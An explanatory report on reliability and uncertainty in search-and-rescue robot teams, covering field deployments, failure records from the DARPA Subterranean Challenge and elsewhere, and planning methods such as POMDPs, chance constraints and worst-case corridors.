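# Reliability and uncertainty in human-robot and multi-agent teams in unpredictable environments

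## What do reliability and uncertainty mean for a robot team?

A human-robot team is at least one person and one robot working towards a shared goal. A multi-agent team is several robots or software agents that make their own decisions but must coordinate. Rescue services and research laboratories send such teams into collapsed buildings, burned factories and volcanic craters, where the ground, the air and the radio link can all change during the work. Their reliability there depends partly on engineering and partly on the people who steer the robots, watch their camera images and decide what to believe.

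On 24 June 2026, two earthquakes struck northern Venezuela. Six days later, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University began to search collapsed buildings in La Guaira with snake robots. Each robot is about 1.2 metres long and made of jointed segments, with a camera at the head and a cable running back to a control box, according to Clubic's *Au Venezuela : des robots serpents fouillent les décombres*. A person steers it with a game controller while software calculates how the segments should bend. The robots had no sensor for mapping the rubble in three dimensions. Carnegie Mellon's *Snake Robots Support Earthquake Search and Rescue in Venezuela* describes one researcher driving a robot from a distance while rescue workers and civilians looked at the images from its camera.

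Chaco Prensa's *Así son los robots serpiente que se usan para buscar sobrevivientes* (2026) describes a building where dogs had detected nobody but infrared cameras had pointed to a possible presence. The robot went between 4.5 and 6 metres into an opening, and the operators concluded that nobody, alive or dead, was there. The team found no survivors in three days at several sites.

### Reliability under stated conditions

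The robots failed at every site if their job was to find a survivor, but they succeeded at that building if their job was to look into a gap that no person could enter and send back usable pictures. Engineers have to define the job before they can measure reliability, which is the probability that a system does its required job, under stated conditions, for a stated time. This definition follows *reliability* (2015), an entry in Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body. The stated time can also be a distance or a number of operating cycles. The conditions include the environment, the stress on the machine, the way people operate it and the maintenance it gets. Electropedia places reliability under the broader term dependability, which also covers how easily people can maintain and support a system, and which it connects with "justified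 confidence".

An engineer can specify the conditions on a factory floor before a robot arrives, but nobody could do that for the searches in La Guaira. Carnegie Mellon University reports changing conditions, equipment failures and repairs during those searches. A reliability figure measured in the laboratory would have applied only to laboratory conditions.

The required job belongs to the team as a whole, not to each machine. After a fire at a German chemical plant in November 2024, a damaged reactor held an explosive gas, and someone had to open a valve beside it without going near. *Lessons from the Field* (Lichtenfeld, Bark and colleagues, 2026) describes how operators more than 200 metres away opened the valve with a ground robot. They had planned to fly a drone inside the building for a second view, but aborted the flight because the radio signal did not reach far enough indoors. The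 team therefore succeeded even though the drone failed at its task. The team could also have failed with every machine working, if the operators had turned the wrong valve. A member of the plant's crisis team sat with them to identify the right one on the camera images.

The simplest mathematical model of reliability assumes that failures arrive at a constant rate λ. The probability of getting through a time t without failure is then

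R(t) = exp(−λt)

and the mean time to failure is 1/λ, as NIST's *Exponential*, a handbook page of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets out. Suppose a robot fails on average once in 20 hours on a test course, so that λ is 0.05 per hour. For a four-hour mission R is exp(−0.2), or 82%. The mean of 20 hours is easy to misread as a lifespan. Only 37% of such robots would last 20 hours, and half would have failed by about the fourteenth.

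Suppose part of the mission runs through loose rubble, where the same robot fails ten times as often, at 0.5 failures per hour. NIST notes that a series of constant rates can approximate a changing one, and the exponents add. With three hours on easy ground and one in rubble, the sum is 3 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.65, and R drops to 52%.

| Hours in rubble, out of four | Exponent | Chance of finishing without failure |
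|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 65% |
| 1 | 0.65 | 52% |
| 2 | 1.10 | 33% |
| 4 | 2.00 | 14% |

The figures are invented, but a short stretch of bad ground dominates the result whenever the harsh rate is much higher than the other. In the one-hour case, that stretch accounts for more than three quarters of the exponent. Someone who knew the rate in rubble and how long the robot would spend there could correct for this, but in an unmapped building nobody knows either number.

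A constant failure rate also ignores wear. *PRoID* (2026), a paper on robots that explore and carry their findings back to a base, uses the more general Weibull model, in which the probability of failure by time t is 1 − exp(−(t/λ)^k). Here λ is a timescale rather than a rate, and setting k to 1 gives the constant-rate formula. With k at 2 and a timescale of 20 hours, a new robot has a 96% chance of surviving its first four hours, while one that has already run for 16 hours has only a 70% chance of surviving the next four. A robot that breaks down during a search loses its unsent data, so a planner should bring it within radio range sooner as the risk grows. *PRoID* assumes that each robot has accurate parameters for its own failure model, which is reasonable in a simulation but hard to achieve in rubble.

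Researchers often estimate how frequently an autonomous robot runs into trouble outdoors from interventions, which are operator actions that change what the robot is doing. *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025) reports the mean time and mean distance between interventions, taken from mission logs. These measures are practical, but they depend on the operator as well as the robot, because a nervous operator steps in sooner than a relaxed one.

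### Chance and lack of knowledge

Uncertainty is what the system or its operators do not know about the surroundings, the system's own state or the outcome of an action. *FlyKites* (2025) formalizes a search like the one in La Guaira, with several robots and one operator. The walls, open space and obstacles are all unknown at the start, and two members of the team can exchange data only where the signal between them exceeds a minimum strength. An operator in this situation cannot tell whether a robot out of range is exploring, stuck or broken. *Traversability-Aware Cooperative Path Planning for Human-UGV Casualty Evacuation* (2026) lists unpredictable human behaviour among the factors that bring uncertainty into every stage of planning for such teams.

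Some uncertainty is chance variation, where the same action in the same conditions turns out differently each time. *DRIVE Through the Unpredictability* (2025) measured how unpredictable each type of terrain makes a robot's response to its commands, using data from two wheeled robots, weighing 75 kg and 470 kg, driven a total of 14.7 km over mud, grass, asphalt, gravel, sand and ice. More driving on ice gives a better estimate of this variation, but the robot still slides about as much as before.

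The rest is lack of knowledge, and this is the part that more data can reduce. Whether a person lay behind that opening in La Guaira was never a matter of chance. There was a fact, the dogs and the infrared cameras pointed to different answers, and a camera pushed a few metres inside settled it for those few metres. (The technical names are aleatory uncertainty for chance and epistemic uncertainty for lack of knowledge.)

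The test-course robot shows both. Five failures in 100 hours give a rate of 0.05 per hour with a standard error of about 0.022, so the true rate could easily be 50% higher. Five hundred failures in 10,000 hours would give the same rate with a tenth of the standard error. The engineers would then know λ very well, but a four-hour mission would still fail 18% of the time. They would also know no more than before about the failure rate in rubble, because all the data would come from the test course.

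The distinction between the two can depend on what the robot can sense. A foot slipping on volcanic ash seems random when the robot cannot sense how deep the ash is, but would seem much less random if it could.

### Operating conditions and shifts

Manufacturers and researchers deal with this by stating a system's operating conditions, which are the range of terrain, weather, light, communications and tasks in which they claim it works. TecnoAndroid's *X30, il robot cane che entra dove l'uomo non può* lists conditions for the X30, a four-legged robot from the Chinese company Deep Robotics: temperatures from −20 to 55 °C, about four hours of running time and a certified level of protection against dust and water. These figures are useful, but they leave out radio reception, acid in the air and whether the floor will hold. Search dogs also have operating conditions, which their handlers learn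 from experience. One handler interviewed in Mott and Williams's *How Can Dog Handlers Help Us Understand the Future of Wilderness Search* explained that hot, dry days make it very hard for a dog to follow a scent.

A shift in conditions, usually called distribution shift in machine learning, is a difference between the conditions a system was built and tested for and those it meets. Simulations can produce one on purpose. *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?* (2026) describes simulated legged robots with up to three weakened leg joints and foot friction between 0.4 and 1.0, plus 80 more robots that each fall outside the set ranges in one respect, such as four or five weak joints or friction as low as 0.25. In such tests the experimenters know exactly which limit they have crossed and by how much, but in the field the limits may not be written down. *One year in a forest* (2026), which covers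 a year of robot navigation in a subarctic forest, attributes many quick failures to disturbances that broke an assumption the system depended on, sometimes an unwritten one.

Several conditions had shifted at once at the chemical plant. Lichtenfeld and colleagues had built a box of extra sensors for their robot, with a laser scanner, thermal cameras and software for search and exploration. They removed it before the mission because it needed a Wi-Fi link that nobody could set up over that distance in the time available, and because it had no protection against corrosive air or firefighting water. They expect, but have not yet tested, that even with the box in place the object-recognition software would probably have done worse than usual, since burned and deformed objects rarely appear in its training images.

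A shift can also affect a robot indirectly. Richter, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Autonomous Gas Monitoring for Volcanic Environments*, took a four-legged robot up Mount Etna. Its feet slipped on loose soil, which jolted its body. The jolts distorted its laser scans, causing its estimate of its own position to drift. They corrected the drift with satellite positioning, which is rarely available inside a collapsed building.

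### Who decides what

How much a shift matters depends on who is in control when it happens. In teleoperation, a person steers the robot directly from a distance. The operators at the chemical plant did this using three camera views and a display of the robot's joint positions, and they took about ten minutes to travel a short distance to the valve. The snake robots were slightly more autonomous, since software moved the joints while a person chose the direction.

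With waypoints, the person marks places on a map and the robot drives between them by itself. Lichtenfeld and colleagues think this would have been particularly useful at the plant, where they knew the reactor's position beforehand. The Etna robot worked at about this level in three of its four missions. An operator placed targets on a map, one program planned a route, and another steered around nearby obstacles that the robot's sensors detected.

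In directed autonomy, the robots act by themselves while a person sets tasks or priority areas, such as "search the east wing before the west". Under full autonomy, they also choose where to go next. *SAFARI* (2026) reports an inspection robot that explored several sites and ran autonomously for 97.6% of mission time, with interventions in only three missions. That share is high, but it doesn't measure reliability. The median mission lasted about ten minutes, and 2.4% of that is about fourteen seconds, which can be enough time for a person to save a mission that would otherwise have ended.

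The level can change. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) proposes that a team agree before the mission on the conditions for passing control between robot and person. A robot could search a building alone, but hand the decision to a person when it has to choose between continuing its task and helping a civilian get out.

Trust is a person's expectation that the robot will do its part when the person depends on it. Reliance is what the person then does, which is either to leave the task to the robot or to take it back. One of the handlers whom Mott and Williams interviewed trusted his dog but did not rely on it. He was confident that the dog was pulling towards the right mountain, but he kept to the area that the search leaders had assigned.

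### Three trades

Every setting of these controls involves a trade-off, such as the one between speed and caution. The chance of finding survivors falls as a mission goes on, as *PA-SaR* (2026), a paper on coordinating search robots, points out, but an unsafe movement can injure a victim, wreck a robot or block a route. At half speed the robot spends twice as long in the rubble, so under the constant-rate formula, slowing down improves its chance of crossing only if it cuts the hourly failure rate by more than half. If the crossing takes two hours instead of one but the rate drops from 0.5 to 0.15 per hour, its chance rises from 61% to 74%, and anyone trapped on the far side waits another hour. Searching more thoroughly also takes longer. In the *SAFARI* missions the robot typically needed 40 seconds to cover half of the area and 208 seconds to cover 90%.

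Setting a detector to miss fewer victims also makes it raise more false alarms. Suppose that two of 100 gaps in a building hold a person, and that a detector flags 90% of the occupied gaps and 10% of the empty ones. Rescuers can expect about twelve alarms, fewer than two of them real. A stricter setting that flags 70% of the occupied gaps and 2% of the empty ones reduces the expected number of alarms to three or four, but raises the expected number of people missed from 0.2 to 0.6. The better setting depends on how long each check takes and what else the rescuers could do with that time, as well as on the detector's accuracy.

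A robot has to weigh acting alone against asking a person for help. Asking takes up the person's attention and the mission's time, and in a building that blocks radio the robot may get no answer. But a robot that never asks will sooner or later carry on confidently in conditions that nobody tested. Whether asking helps also depends on the person, who may know less about the location than the robot does, and whose trust may not be calibrated, meaning matched to what the robot can do in that situation.

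## How do robot teams fail in real disasters and field trials?

The hypothetical robot that failed once in 20 hours would have been one of the more dependable ground robots of the early 2000s. Jennifer Carlson and Robin Murphy at the University of South Florida collected records of how mobile robots broke down, with rescue and military work in mind. *Reliability analysis of mobile robots* (Carlson and Murphy, 2003) covered 13 robots over two years. *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures* (Carlson, Murphy and Nelson, 2004) extended the records to 15 robots and three years. *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) combined ten studies of unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs), including one about the robots that searched the ruins of the World Trade Center in 2001.

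| Analysis | Mean time between failures | Availability | Most common source of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlson and Murphy, 2003 | 8 hours | under 50% | the robot's body and drive, 42% (field robots) |
| Carlson and colleagues, 2004 | 24 hours | 54% | control system, 32% |
| Carlson and Murphy, 2005 | 6 to 20 hours | – | moving parts and tools, 50% in one study; control system, 54% in another |

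Availability is the share of time a robot is fit to use, usually calculated as the time between failures divided by that time plus the downtime. With 24 hours between failures, 54% availability means about 20 hours out of service for each breakdown. If failures occur at a constant rate, a robot that averages 8 hours between failures has a 61% chance of finishing a four-hour mission, and one that averages 24 hours has an 85% chance. But Carlson and colleagues warned against using their averages this way, because the times between failures and the repair times varied too widely to predict the next one.

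Carlson (2004) points out in *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* that the averages also depend on what counts as a failure. In two of her sources, operators could repair about two thirds of the failures on the spot. In another, 94% of failures stopped the robot's task until someone made the repair.

### Newer records

These robots are more than twenty years old, and nobody appears to have repeated the exercise for current rescue robots. The best recent failure data come from forests and the deep sea.

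In *ForEnt*, Kirdwichai and Tarapore (2026) walked a small four-legged robot through eight woodland sites near Southampton and recorded 69 entrapments in 1.7 km, or one every 25 metres. The robot tripped 33 times, mostly on fallen logs, caught its legs in vegetation 21 times, got stuck with its body resting on a log or branch ten times, and sank into soft ground five times. This failure rate isn't typical, because the researchers picked terrain that would trap the robot and the operator kept it pushing forward for about three seconds after it got stuck. In *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots*, where the aim was to measure trees, the robots operated autonomously for 90% of the mission time, and most interventions lasted under 20 seconds. The interventions clustered in a few parts of the missions, so an average over the whole route would understate how often the robots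 needed help there.

Thierauf and Scheutz had far more data in *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, which covers 445 dives by Sentry, an underwater survey robot, over about 5,400 hours. Something departed from the plan in 43% of the dives, but the crew aborted only 5.4%. That is roughly one troubled dive for every 28 hours of operation and one aborted dive for every 225. On one dive, a methane sensor mounted outside the robot created so much drag that the robot wandered off its track, but it still surveyed all the planned depths. A robot can evidently fail often and still have few missions aborted, at least in open water, where it has much more room than in rubble to wander off course and recover.

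Software, hardware, the environment and people all contributed to Sentry's problems, and none accounted for a majority. This breakdown is somewhat uncertain because Thierauf and Scheutz used two language models to classify the crew's written reports, and the models agreed on only 68% of 387 classifications. The researchers settled the rest by hand.

### A contest underground

The richest record for search comes from the Subterranean Challenge, a contest that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran between 2018 and 2021. Teams sent robots into tunnels in August 2019 and into a multi-storey urban underground in February 2020. DARPA cancelled a cave round later that year, then combined all three settings in a final in September 2021. A separate track ran entirely in simulation.

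*Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues, 2022) describes the rules of the final. Teams searched a course that none of them had mapped for 40 objects, including mannequins, phones, backpacks and rooms full of gas. Each team had half an hour to set up and one hour to search, and only one human supervisor could manage the robots during the run. A team scored a point for naming an object correctly and reporting its position to within 5 metres. It could submit no more than 45 reports, which discouraged guessing. DARPA rearranged the course after each practice run, and for the final it added an opening that closed behind a robot and an object that fell from the ceiling.

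CERBERUS, an international group of universities and companies, tied with the Australian team CSIRO Data61 at 23 points and won because it had scored its last point earlier. The other six teams scored between 2 and 18. After three years of preparation, the top two teams each found just over half of the objects. CERBERUS's four walking robots operated for 31% to 69% of their time on the course. The remainder includes any time a robot stood still, whatever the reason.

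### Getting stuck

In the first practice run, one of those robots caught a foot in a railway track, a predictable obstacle in a tunnel. As it tried to walk on, its motors drew too much current, and its electronics detected the overload and cut the power. The robot did not use the overload to detect that a foot was trapped. In the final, the team's route planner steered around high rails where it could, and elsewhere turned the robot so that it walked with the rail between its legs.

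Vines are harder to plan for because leaf litter hides them. Kirdwichai and Tarapore tested an existing detector that compares the force a robot's joints should need with the force they actually use. It worked when the robot moved steadily, but it caught only 17% of cases across the whole dataset because it assumes the body moves smoothly, and forest ground jolts it. Detecting that the robot has stopped is much easier. To label their data, the researchers flagged any period longer than three seconds when the robot moved at least 0.3 metres per second slower than commanded, and a person then removed the false alarms. A robot can therefore usually detect that it is stuck but often can't identify the cause. The cause matters because reversing may free a leg from a vine but do nothing for a robot whose legs are hanging in the air.

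Sometimes one part of a robot's software has information that another part needs but never receives. Two construction cones on the course left a gap too narrow for a CERBERUS robot. The program that planned exploration kept routing the robot through the gap, and the program that checked each step kept rejecting those routes. The robot was safe but lost time on every attempt.

### Smoke, darkness and blind spots

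DARPA had told the teams to expect dust, fog, smoke and darkness. In the final, robots set off smoke machines as they moved, and the smoke gave the cameras false features to track. The CERBERUS robots got through because they combined several kinds of sensor to estimate their position. Their lamps reached about 7 metres, which was enough in a tunnel but left most of the cave dark. The operators at the German chemical plant also had trouble seeing in the dim late-autumn light, and Lichtenfeld and colleagues describe how they added a flashlight to the robot's arm and marked the tip of its tool with yellow tape.

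A robot can detect much of this itself, because its camera finds few stable features in smoke or darkness. It is worse off when every sensor works normally but its picture of its surroundings is wrong. One CERBERUS robot was about to pass a scaffolding pole on the right when its planner switched to a route on the left. A delay of up to half a second between planning and walking helped bring the robot so close to the pole that its sensors could no longer detect it. The pole vanished from the robot's map, and every new route led straight through the pole. The robot stayed stuck for about 20 seconds, until it happened to drift sideways.

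The bog in the *ForEnt* data caused the same kind of error. Kirdwichai and Tarapore trained four versions of a program on the first half of each route to judge from camera images where the robot could walk, then tested them on the second half. On a 68-metre route with waterlogged soil, all four were right less than 20% of the time, when random guessing would have been right about half the time. The bog looked like firm ground in the images, though anyone who knew that wood could have warned the team.

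### Losing position

Underground, a robot has no satellite signal and must work out its position from its movements and what its sensors detect, so small errors add up. In the 2019 tunnel round, the team CTU-CRAS-NORLAB used up ten reports on a single object because a robot whose position estimate had drifted kept placing it wrongly. *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments* (2021) calls the effect "map bending". The team traced part of the problem to the way its tracked robots used gravity measurements. On a wheeled robot, the computer was too slow to match successive laser scans often enough, so the team added a tracking camera and lights.

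Engineers can expect drift but can't predict how large it will be on a given route. A robot can detect it by returning to a place it has already mapped, or by finding a contradiction in its data. On one CERBERUS robot, drift raised the map of the floor until the ground appeared to be at the robot's knees. The software detected that this was impossible, deleted the map and started again. Without such a contradiction, a robot can report a precise but wrong position with no sign of error.

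Combining maps from several robots can reduce drift, but CERBERUS could not rely on it during the final. A long white corridor gave the cameras almost nothing to recognize, which led to false matches and skewed the combined map, so the supervisor went back to the maps each robot had made alone. When the team reprocessed the data after the contest, the combined map had average errors of 20 to 36 centimetres, compared with 22 to 181 during the run. Even the larger errors were well within the 5-metre limit, so the individual maps were good enough here.

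### Losing the radio link

In 2005, Carlson and Murphy listed short radio range and low bandwidth among the common causes of failure. *Strengthening Multi-Robot Systems for SAR* (2025) still reports signal problems in confined spaces, based on realistic exercises with emergency services. At the chemical plant, the operators needed two relays on nearby roofs to steer the ground robot from a safe distance. They could not also set up a Wi-Fi link, partly because of the steel-reinforced brick walls.

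Any robot can detect a lost link, so its response matters more. In the final, an obstacle blocked a CERBERUS robot called ANYmal 1 on its way to a new area. After a while it switched to a fallback, the simple behaviour a system uses when it can no longer do its task. The fallback was to retrace its steps, but the obstacle blocked that route too. Only the supervisor could cancel the fallback, and the robot was out of radio range. He didn't realize it was still working, and it stayed there until the end of the run. Another robot, ANYmal 4, got stuck in almost the same way but within radio range, and the supervisor cancelled its fallback and sent it elsewhere.

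The team could have avoided the problem by keeping every robot within range. It had tried this in the second practice run to keep all its robots intact for the final, but they explored less ground than the day before. As a compromise, in the final it let each robot explore out of range for 5 to 13 minutes before it had to come back. Tranzatto and colleagues think this worked better than long solo missions, although it gave the supervisor more to do.

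### Power

A flat battery is an obvious way for a robot to fail, but such failures are among the harder ones to document. The overloaded robot on the railway track lost power, but its battery wasn't empty. Military Times reports that a robot named Alex collapsed and was taken off the field on a gurney during a US Army contest for humanoid robots that ended in September 2026, but it gives no cause. One of the developers complained that no existing robot can do what the Army wanted, which was to run at 28 miles per hour with a 50-pound load and keep going for 24 hours.

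Battery failures may be rare in the records because crews can measure the charge and plan around it, and because contest runs are short. The energy a robot will need to get home is less certain. Thierauf and Scheutz give the example of a robot that follows its planned path badly and so uses more energy throughout the mission, but nobody notices a problem until the end.

### Operator error

Carlson separates slips, in which a person fails to do what they intended, from mistakes, in which the intention was wrong. Slips were more common in her cases. CERBERUS probably lost the use of its small drone in the final because of a slip. The team did not use a software feature that would have guided the drone through the entrance, so the drone explored the space above the starting area and a safety pilot had to land it.

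The more damaging error was a deliberate setting. DARPA defined a gas-filled room as one with at least 3,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide. CERBERUS set its robots to report at 1,500, hoping to detect leaks from further away. One robot then sent 30 gas reports in five minutes. The supervisor had to work through them while directing the other robots, and he scored no points between the 15th and the 33rd minute. This is the trade-off between missed victims and false alarms, but here the false alarms took up the supervisor's attention. The robot could not have detected the error, because its gas readings were correct.

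CTU-CRAS-NORLAB made last-second changes before one of its tunnel runs, and all its tracked robots drove into the walls. CERBERUS considered changing its software on the eve of the final but decided against it, which Tranzatto and colleagues regard as crucial. Both teams knew that untested changes were risky, but it was hard to leave a known fault in place, even though the repair might be worse.

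### What rescuers use now

People steer most of the robots that work in real emergencies. They steered the ground robot at the chemical plant and the snake robots in Venezuela, and they steer most rescue drones. Castanet's *How tiny drones inspired by bats could save lives* mentions drones that found people on rooftops during floods in Pakistan, located a man behind a waterfall in California and helped to find a safe route to three trapped miners in Canada. In the same article, Ryan Williams of Virginia Tech says that deployment of drones that could work in swarms and decide for themselves where to search "is effectively nil". The article is undated, but the events it mentions suggest it was written in autumn 2025.

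His statement still seems to hold in late 2026. WAMC's *Fighting wildfires with robots and artificial intelligence*, from the end of October, reports that US agencies already use drones to map fires, find hotspots and light controlled burns, but that robots and AI-enabled drones are not ready for routine wildfire work. In cities, the obstacles are partly organizational. According to *Applying Ground Robot Fleets in Urban Search* (2026), search agencies have legal responsibilities and need plans they can explain and audit, and ground robots play only a limited role in their work.

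Teams with more autonomy have operated in exercises. *When a Catastrophe Is Too Big or Dangerous* (Tucker, 2026) is an eyewitness account of two drones and three four-legged robots from the University of Maryland searching a staged 13-vehicle crash with about two dozen casualties. In the ten minutes before the medics went in, the robots located casualties, assessed their injuries and sent the results to the medics' tablets. *UMD’s Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage…* (Herschbach, 2026) reports that the same team won DARPA's Triage Challenge in November 2026, which also used actors and mannequins. These trials were much more realistic than laboratory tests, but the organizers could stop them at any time and nobody's life depended on the result. Williams's remark was an expert's impression, not a count, so an unpublicized deployment could still prove him wrong.

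### What better hardware can fix

Better hardware would prevent some of these failures. A sealed sensor box could have withstood the air in the chemical plant, which damaged even the commercial robot's seals and tracks. A larger walking robot has more clearance above vines and logs. Engineers at Worcester Polytechnic Institute are building a small drone that uses ultrasound, as bats do, to detect obstacles in smoke and darkness. CBS News' *Bats master the dark with sound* describes demonstrations in which the drone stopped before obstacles in a dark room full of smoke and artificial snow. The propellers at first drowned out the echoes, so the engineers printed shells to reduce the noise.

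New hardware brings new faults, however. *Modular, Resilient, and Scalable System Design Approaches* (2024) notes that CTU-CRAS-NORLAB came to treat component failures as inevitable because the newest equipment was already working at its limits. Equipment can also go unused when the supervisor is overloaded. CERBERUS had eight radio relays that its robots could drop along the way but dropped only three, partly because the supervisor was too busy to decide where to put them.

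Other failures happened because the team did not know enough about the surroundings. Nobody could have known which passage would close behind a robot, and better legs or lamps would not have helped. Better sensors can turn some of these unknowns into ordinary engineering problems, for instance by measuring how soft the ground is before the robot steps on it, but they cannot detect an obstacle that has not yet fallen.

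A team can still prepare for what it doesn't know. The operators at the chemical plant could not predict exactly where their robot would stand relative to the valve, so they extended its arm with a loop of metal rope instead of a rigid gripper. The loop could turn the lever even if the robot stood slightly out of place. ANYmal 1 might have got out by itself, even without warning of the obstacle, if its software had allowed it to stop retracing its steps and plan a new route, as ANYmal 4 did on the supervisor's command.

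## How can a robot plan when it cannot predict its surroundings?

After the scaffolding pole vanished from its map, the CERBERUS robot planned as if the space were empty. A planner that kept a probability for each possibility could have treated the pole as probably still there, since poles rarely disappear. Planning with probabilities is one of three broad ways to handle surroundings that a robot can't predict. Engineers can also limit how bad the unlucky outcomes get, or plan for the worst that could physically happen. Each approach needs some information in advance and has a drawback, usually that it takes more time.

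### Planning with beliefs

The standard model for planning with probabilities is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It lists the states the world could be in, the actions the robot can take, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. It also lists the observations the robot might get, the probability of each observation in each state, and the rewards or penalties. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. "Partially observable" means that the robot never observes the state directly, so it chooses its actions based on a belief, which assigns a probability to every possible state.

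After an action a and an observation o, the new belief that the world is in state s′ is

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o)

Here b is the old belief, T is the probability that the action turns state s into s′, and O is the probability of the observation in state s′. Dividing by P(o), the overall probability of the observation, makes the new beliefs add up to 1.

Suppose a robot is at the mouth of a passage that has a 60% chance of being open. Its sensor reads "clear" for 90% of open passages, but also for 30% of blocked ones, because dust can hide rubble. Looking doesn't change the passage, so the robot only needs to account for the sensor's errors when it updates its belief. The probability that the passage is open and the sensor reads "clear" is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and the probability that it is blocked and the sensor reads "clear" is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. After a "clear" reading,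 the robot's belief that the passage is open therefore rises to 0.54/(0.54 + 0.12), or 82%. If 5% of open passages collapse while the robot waits, the belief falls to 78%.

Suppose also that crossing an open passage takes 4 minutes, entering a blocked one takes 30, and a detour takes 12. Entering without looking takes 14.4 minutes on average, so the detour is better. But the robot could also spend one minute looking, then enter if the reading shows no blockage and take the detour otherwise. This averages 10.8 minutes, including the look. Looking is worth the extra minute because the reading can change what the robot does next. A POMDP planner does this calculation for every action, so it needs no separate rule about when to gather information.

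After one clear reading, a second look would save another 38 seconds on average if its errors were independent of the first look's. If the same dust distorts both readings, the second look wastes a minute, and a planner that assumes independence will raise its belief to 93% without good reason.

Exact solutions are feasible only for small problems, because a complete plan has to specify an action after every possible sequence of observations. With three actions and two possible observations, there are 27 plans for two steps, 2,187 for three and about 600 trillion for five. Good algorithms can discard most of these plans, but the number of states also grows quickly. Twenty passages that may each be open or blocked give more than a million combinations.

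Planning for a team is harder still because no robot has all of the team's observations. Nair and Tambe (2011), in *Hybrid BDI-POMDP Framework for Multiagent Teaming*, cite a proof that finding the best joint plan is NEXP-complete, so no algorithm can solve every such problem in polynomial time. To simplify the problem, they had people write most of the team's plan and used a computer only to decide who should do what. They tested this in a disaster simulator with five fire engines, five ambulances and two fires. The number of civilians at each fire was unknown at the start, and the ambulances could not begin until the fire engines had finished. The computer's allocations were about as good as those of human experts, but this method can't correct mistakes in the part that people wrote.

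A single robot can also save effort by tracking only the uncertainty that matters for its next move. IEEE Spectrum's *Modeling Uncertainty Helps MIT's Drone Zip Around Obstacles* describes NanoMap, an older planner for drones flying at 10 metres per second. It stores a series of depth images and records how uncertain the drone's position was for each. To plan a path through space outside the camera's current view, it searches the stored images for the least uncertain view of that space. If it finds no good view, the drone slows down and looks around, so it loses time only where its information is poor.

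The weak point of belief planning is that someone has to supply the probabilities. One of these is how often the sensor wrongly reports "clear", which nobody has measured for the dust in a particular collapsed building. If the sensor in the example reported "clear" for 60% of blocked passages rather than 30%, the belief that the passage is clear would be 69% instead of 82% after a clear reading, and entering would be no better than the detour.

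### Limiting the risk

Even when the probabilities are correct, a plan with a good average outcome can carry a small risk of disaster. Suppose route A to a casualty always takes 10 minutes. Route B takes 6 minutes with a probability of 0.95, but part of it sometimes gives way, so it takes 60 minutes with a probability of 0.05. The average for B is 0.95 × 6 + 0.05 × 60 = 8.7 minutes, so a planner that minimizes average time will choose B.

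A chance constraint limits the probability of a bad event. If the limit is a 1% chance of the trip exceeding 15 minutes, the planner has to choose A. If the limit is 5%, B is only just allowed. B would still be allowed if the bad case took 600 minutes, because the constraint does not depend on how late the robot is.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does take account of it. It is a measure of tail risk, the size of the losses in the worst small share of outcomes, and it is simply the average over that share. In 100 typical trips on route B, the worst ten would be five of 60 minutes and five of 6 minutes, which average 33. On route A the worst ten also average 10 minutes. A formula gives the same result for any distribution of times:

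CVaR = the minimum over z of [z + E(max(X − z, 0)) / α]

X is the travel time, E is the average, α is the share of outcomes to include, and z is a trial value. For route B with α = 0.1, the minimum is at z = 6, which gives 6 + (0.05 × 54)/0.1 = 33.

| Measure | Route A | Route B | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 10 minutes | 8.7 minutes | B |
| Average of the worst tenth | 10 minutes | 33 minutes | A |
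| Chance of taking over 15 minutes | 0% | 5% | A |
| Chance of taking over 8 minutes | 100% | 5% | B |

Route B has the lower CVaR only when α is above 0.675, so A is the better choice for anyone who cares mainly about bad outcomes. But A, the cautious route, can be worse for the casualty, as the last row shows. If someone will bleed to death within eight minutes, A is always too slow, while B is fast enough on 95% of trips.

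All of this depends on the 5% figure. If the true probability of a bad trip were above 7.4%, B would be slower even on average. A record of five bad trips in 100 would not be enough to be confident that B is faster on average, a problem that also affected the test-course robot's failure rate. Estimates of tail risk tend to be less reliable than estimates of the average because they depend mostly on the few bad cases.

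Planners for moving robots often use chance constraints, which limit the probability of a collision at each of many short time steps. A limit of 1% per step allows a 63% chance of at least one collision over 100 independent steps, so the limit for each step has to be much stricter than the limit for the mission. *SANDO* (Kondo, Tordesillas and colleagues, 2026) also points out that these planners check for collisions only at the time steps. A drone that flies at 5 metres per second and checks every tenth of a second covers half a metre between checks. Other planners treat risk as a penalty when comparing routes, which makes them less likely to choose a dangerous route but does not rule it out.

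A planner can also be cautious without using probabilities. *Traversability-Aware Cooperative Path Planning for Human-UGV Casualty Evacuation* has a "Safe" setting that favours gentle slopes even if the path is longer, and it keeps a vehicle carrying a casualty off any slope steeper than 20%. These rules are easy to explain to a rescue team, but they require a complete map, which the planner had because the terrain was synthetic.

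### Planning for the worst case

Worst-case planning uses limits instead of probabilities. The World Economic Forum (2016) reported an early example, in which Anirudha Majumdar at MIT gave a small fixed-wing plane a library of dozens of "funnels". Each funnel marked out the plane's worst-case behaviour, including the effect of wind gusts, and the plane searched the library as it flew.

SANDO, also from MIT, extends the idea to moving obstacles. It uses a laser scanner or depth camera to divide space into free, occupied and unobserved cells, estimates where each moving obstacle is, and picks a rough route away from crowded areas. It then divides the planning period into short time slices and, for each slice, enlarges every moving obstacle by the furthest distance it could have travelled by the end of that slice, plus margins for measurement error and the drone's own size. It treats unobserved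 space as occupied, and can enlarge that too in case something comes out of it. On a real drone, SANDO typically makes a new plan in 18 to 36 milliseconds.

The remaining space is a corridor that changes from slice to slice, and the software looks for a smooth path inside it. The path is made of curves, each of which stays within the shape formed by its four control points. Keeping those points inside the corridor therefore keeps the whole curve inside, even between time steps.

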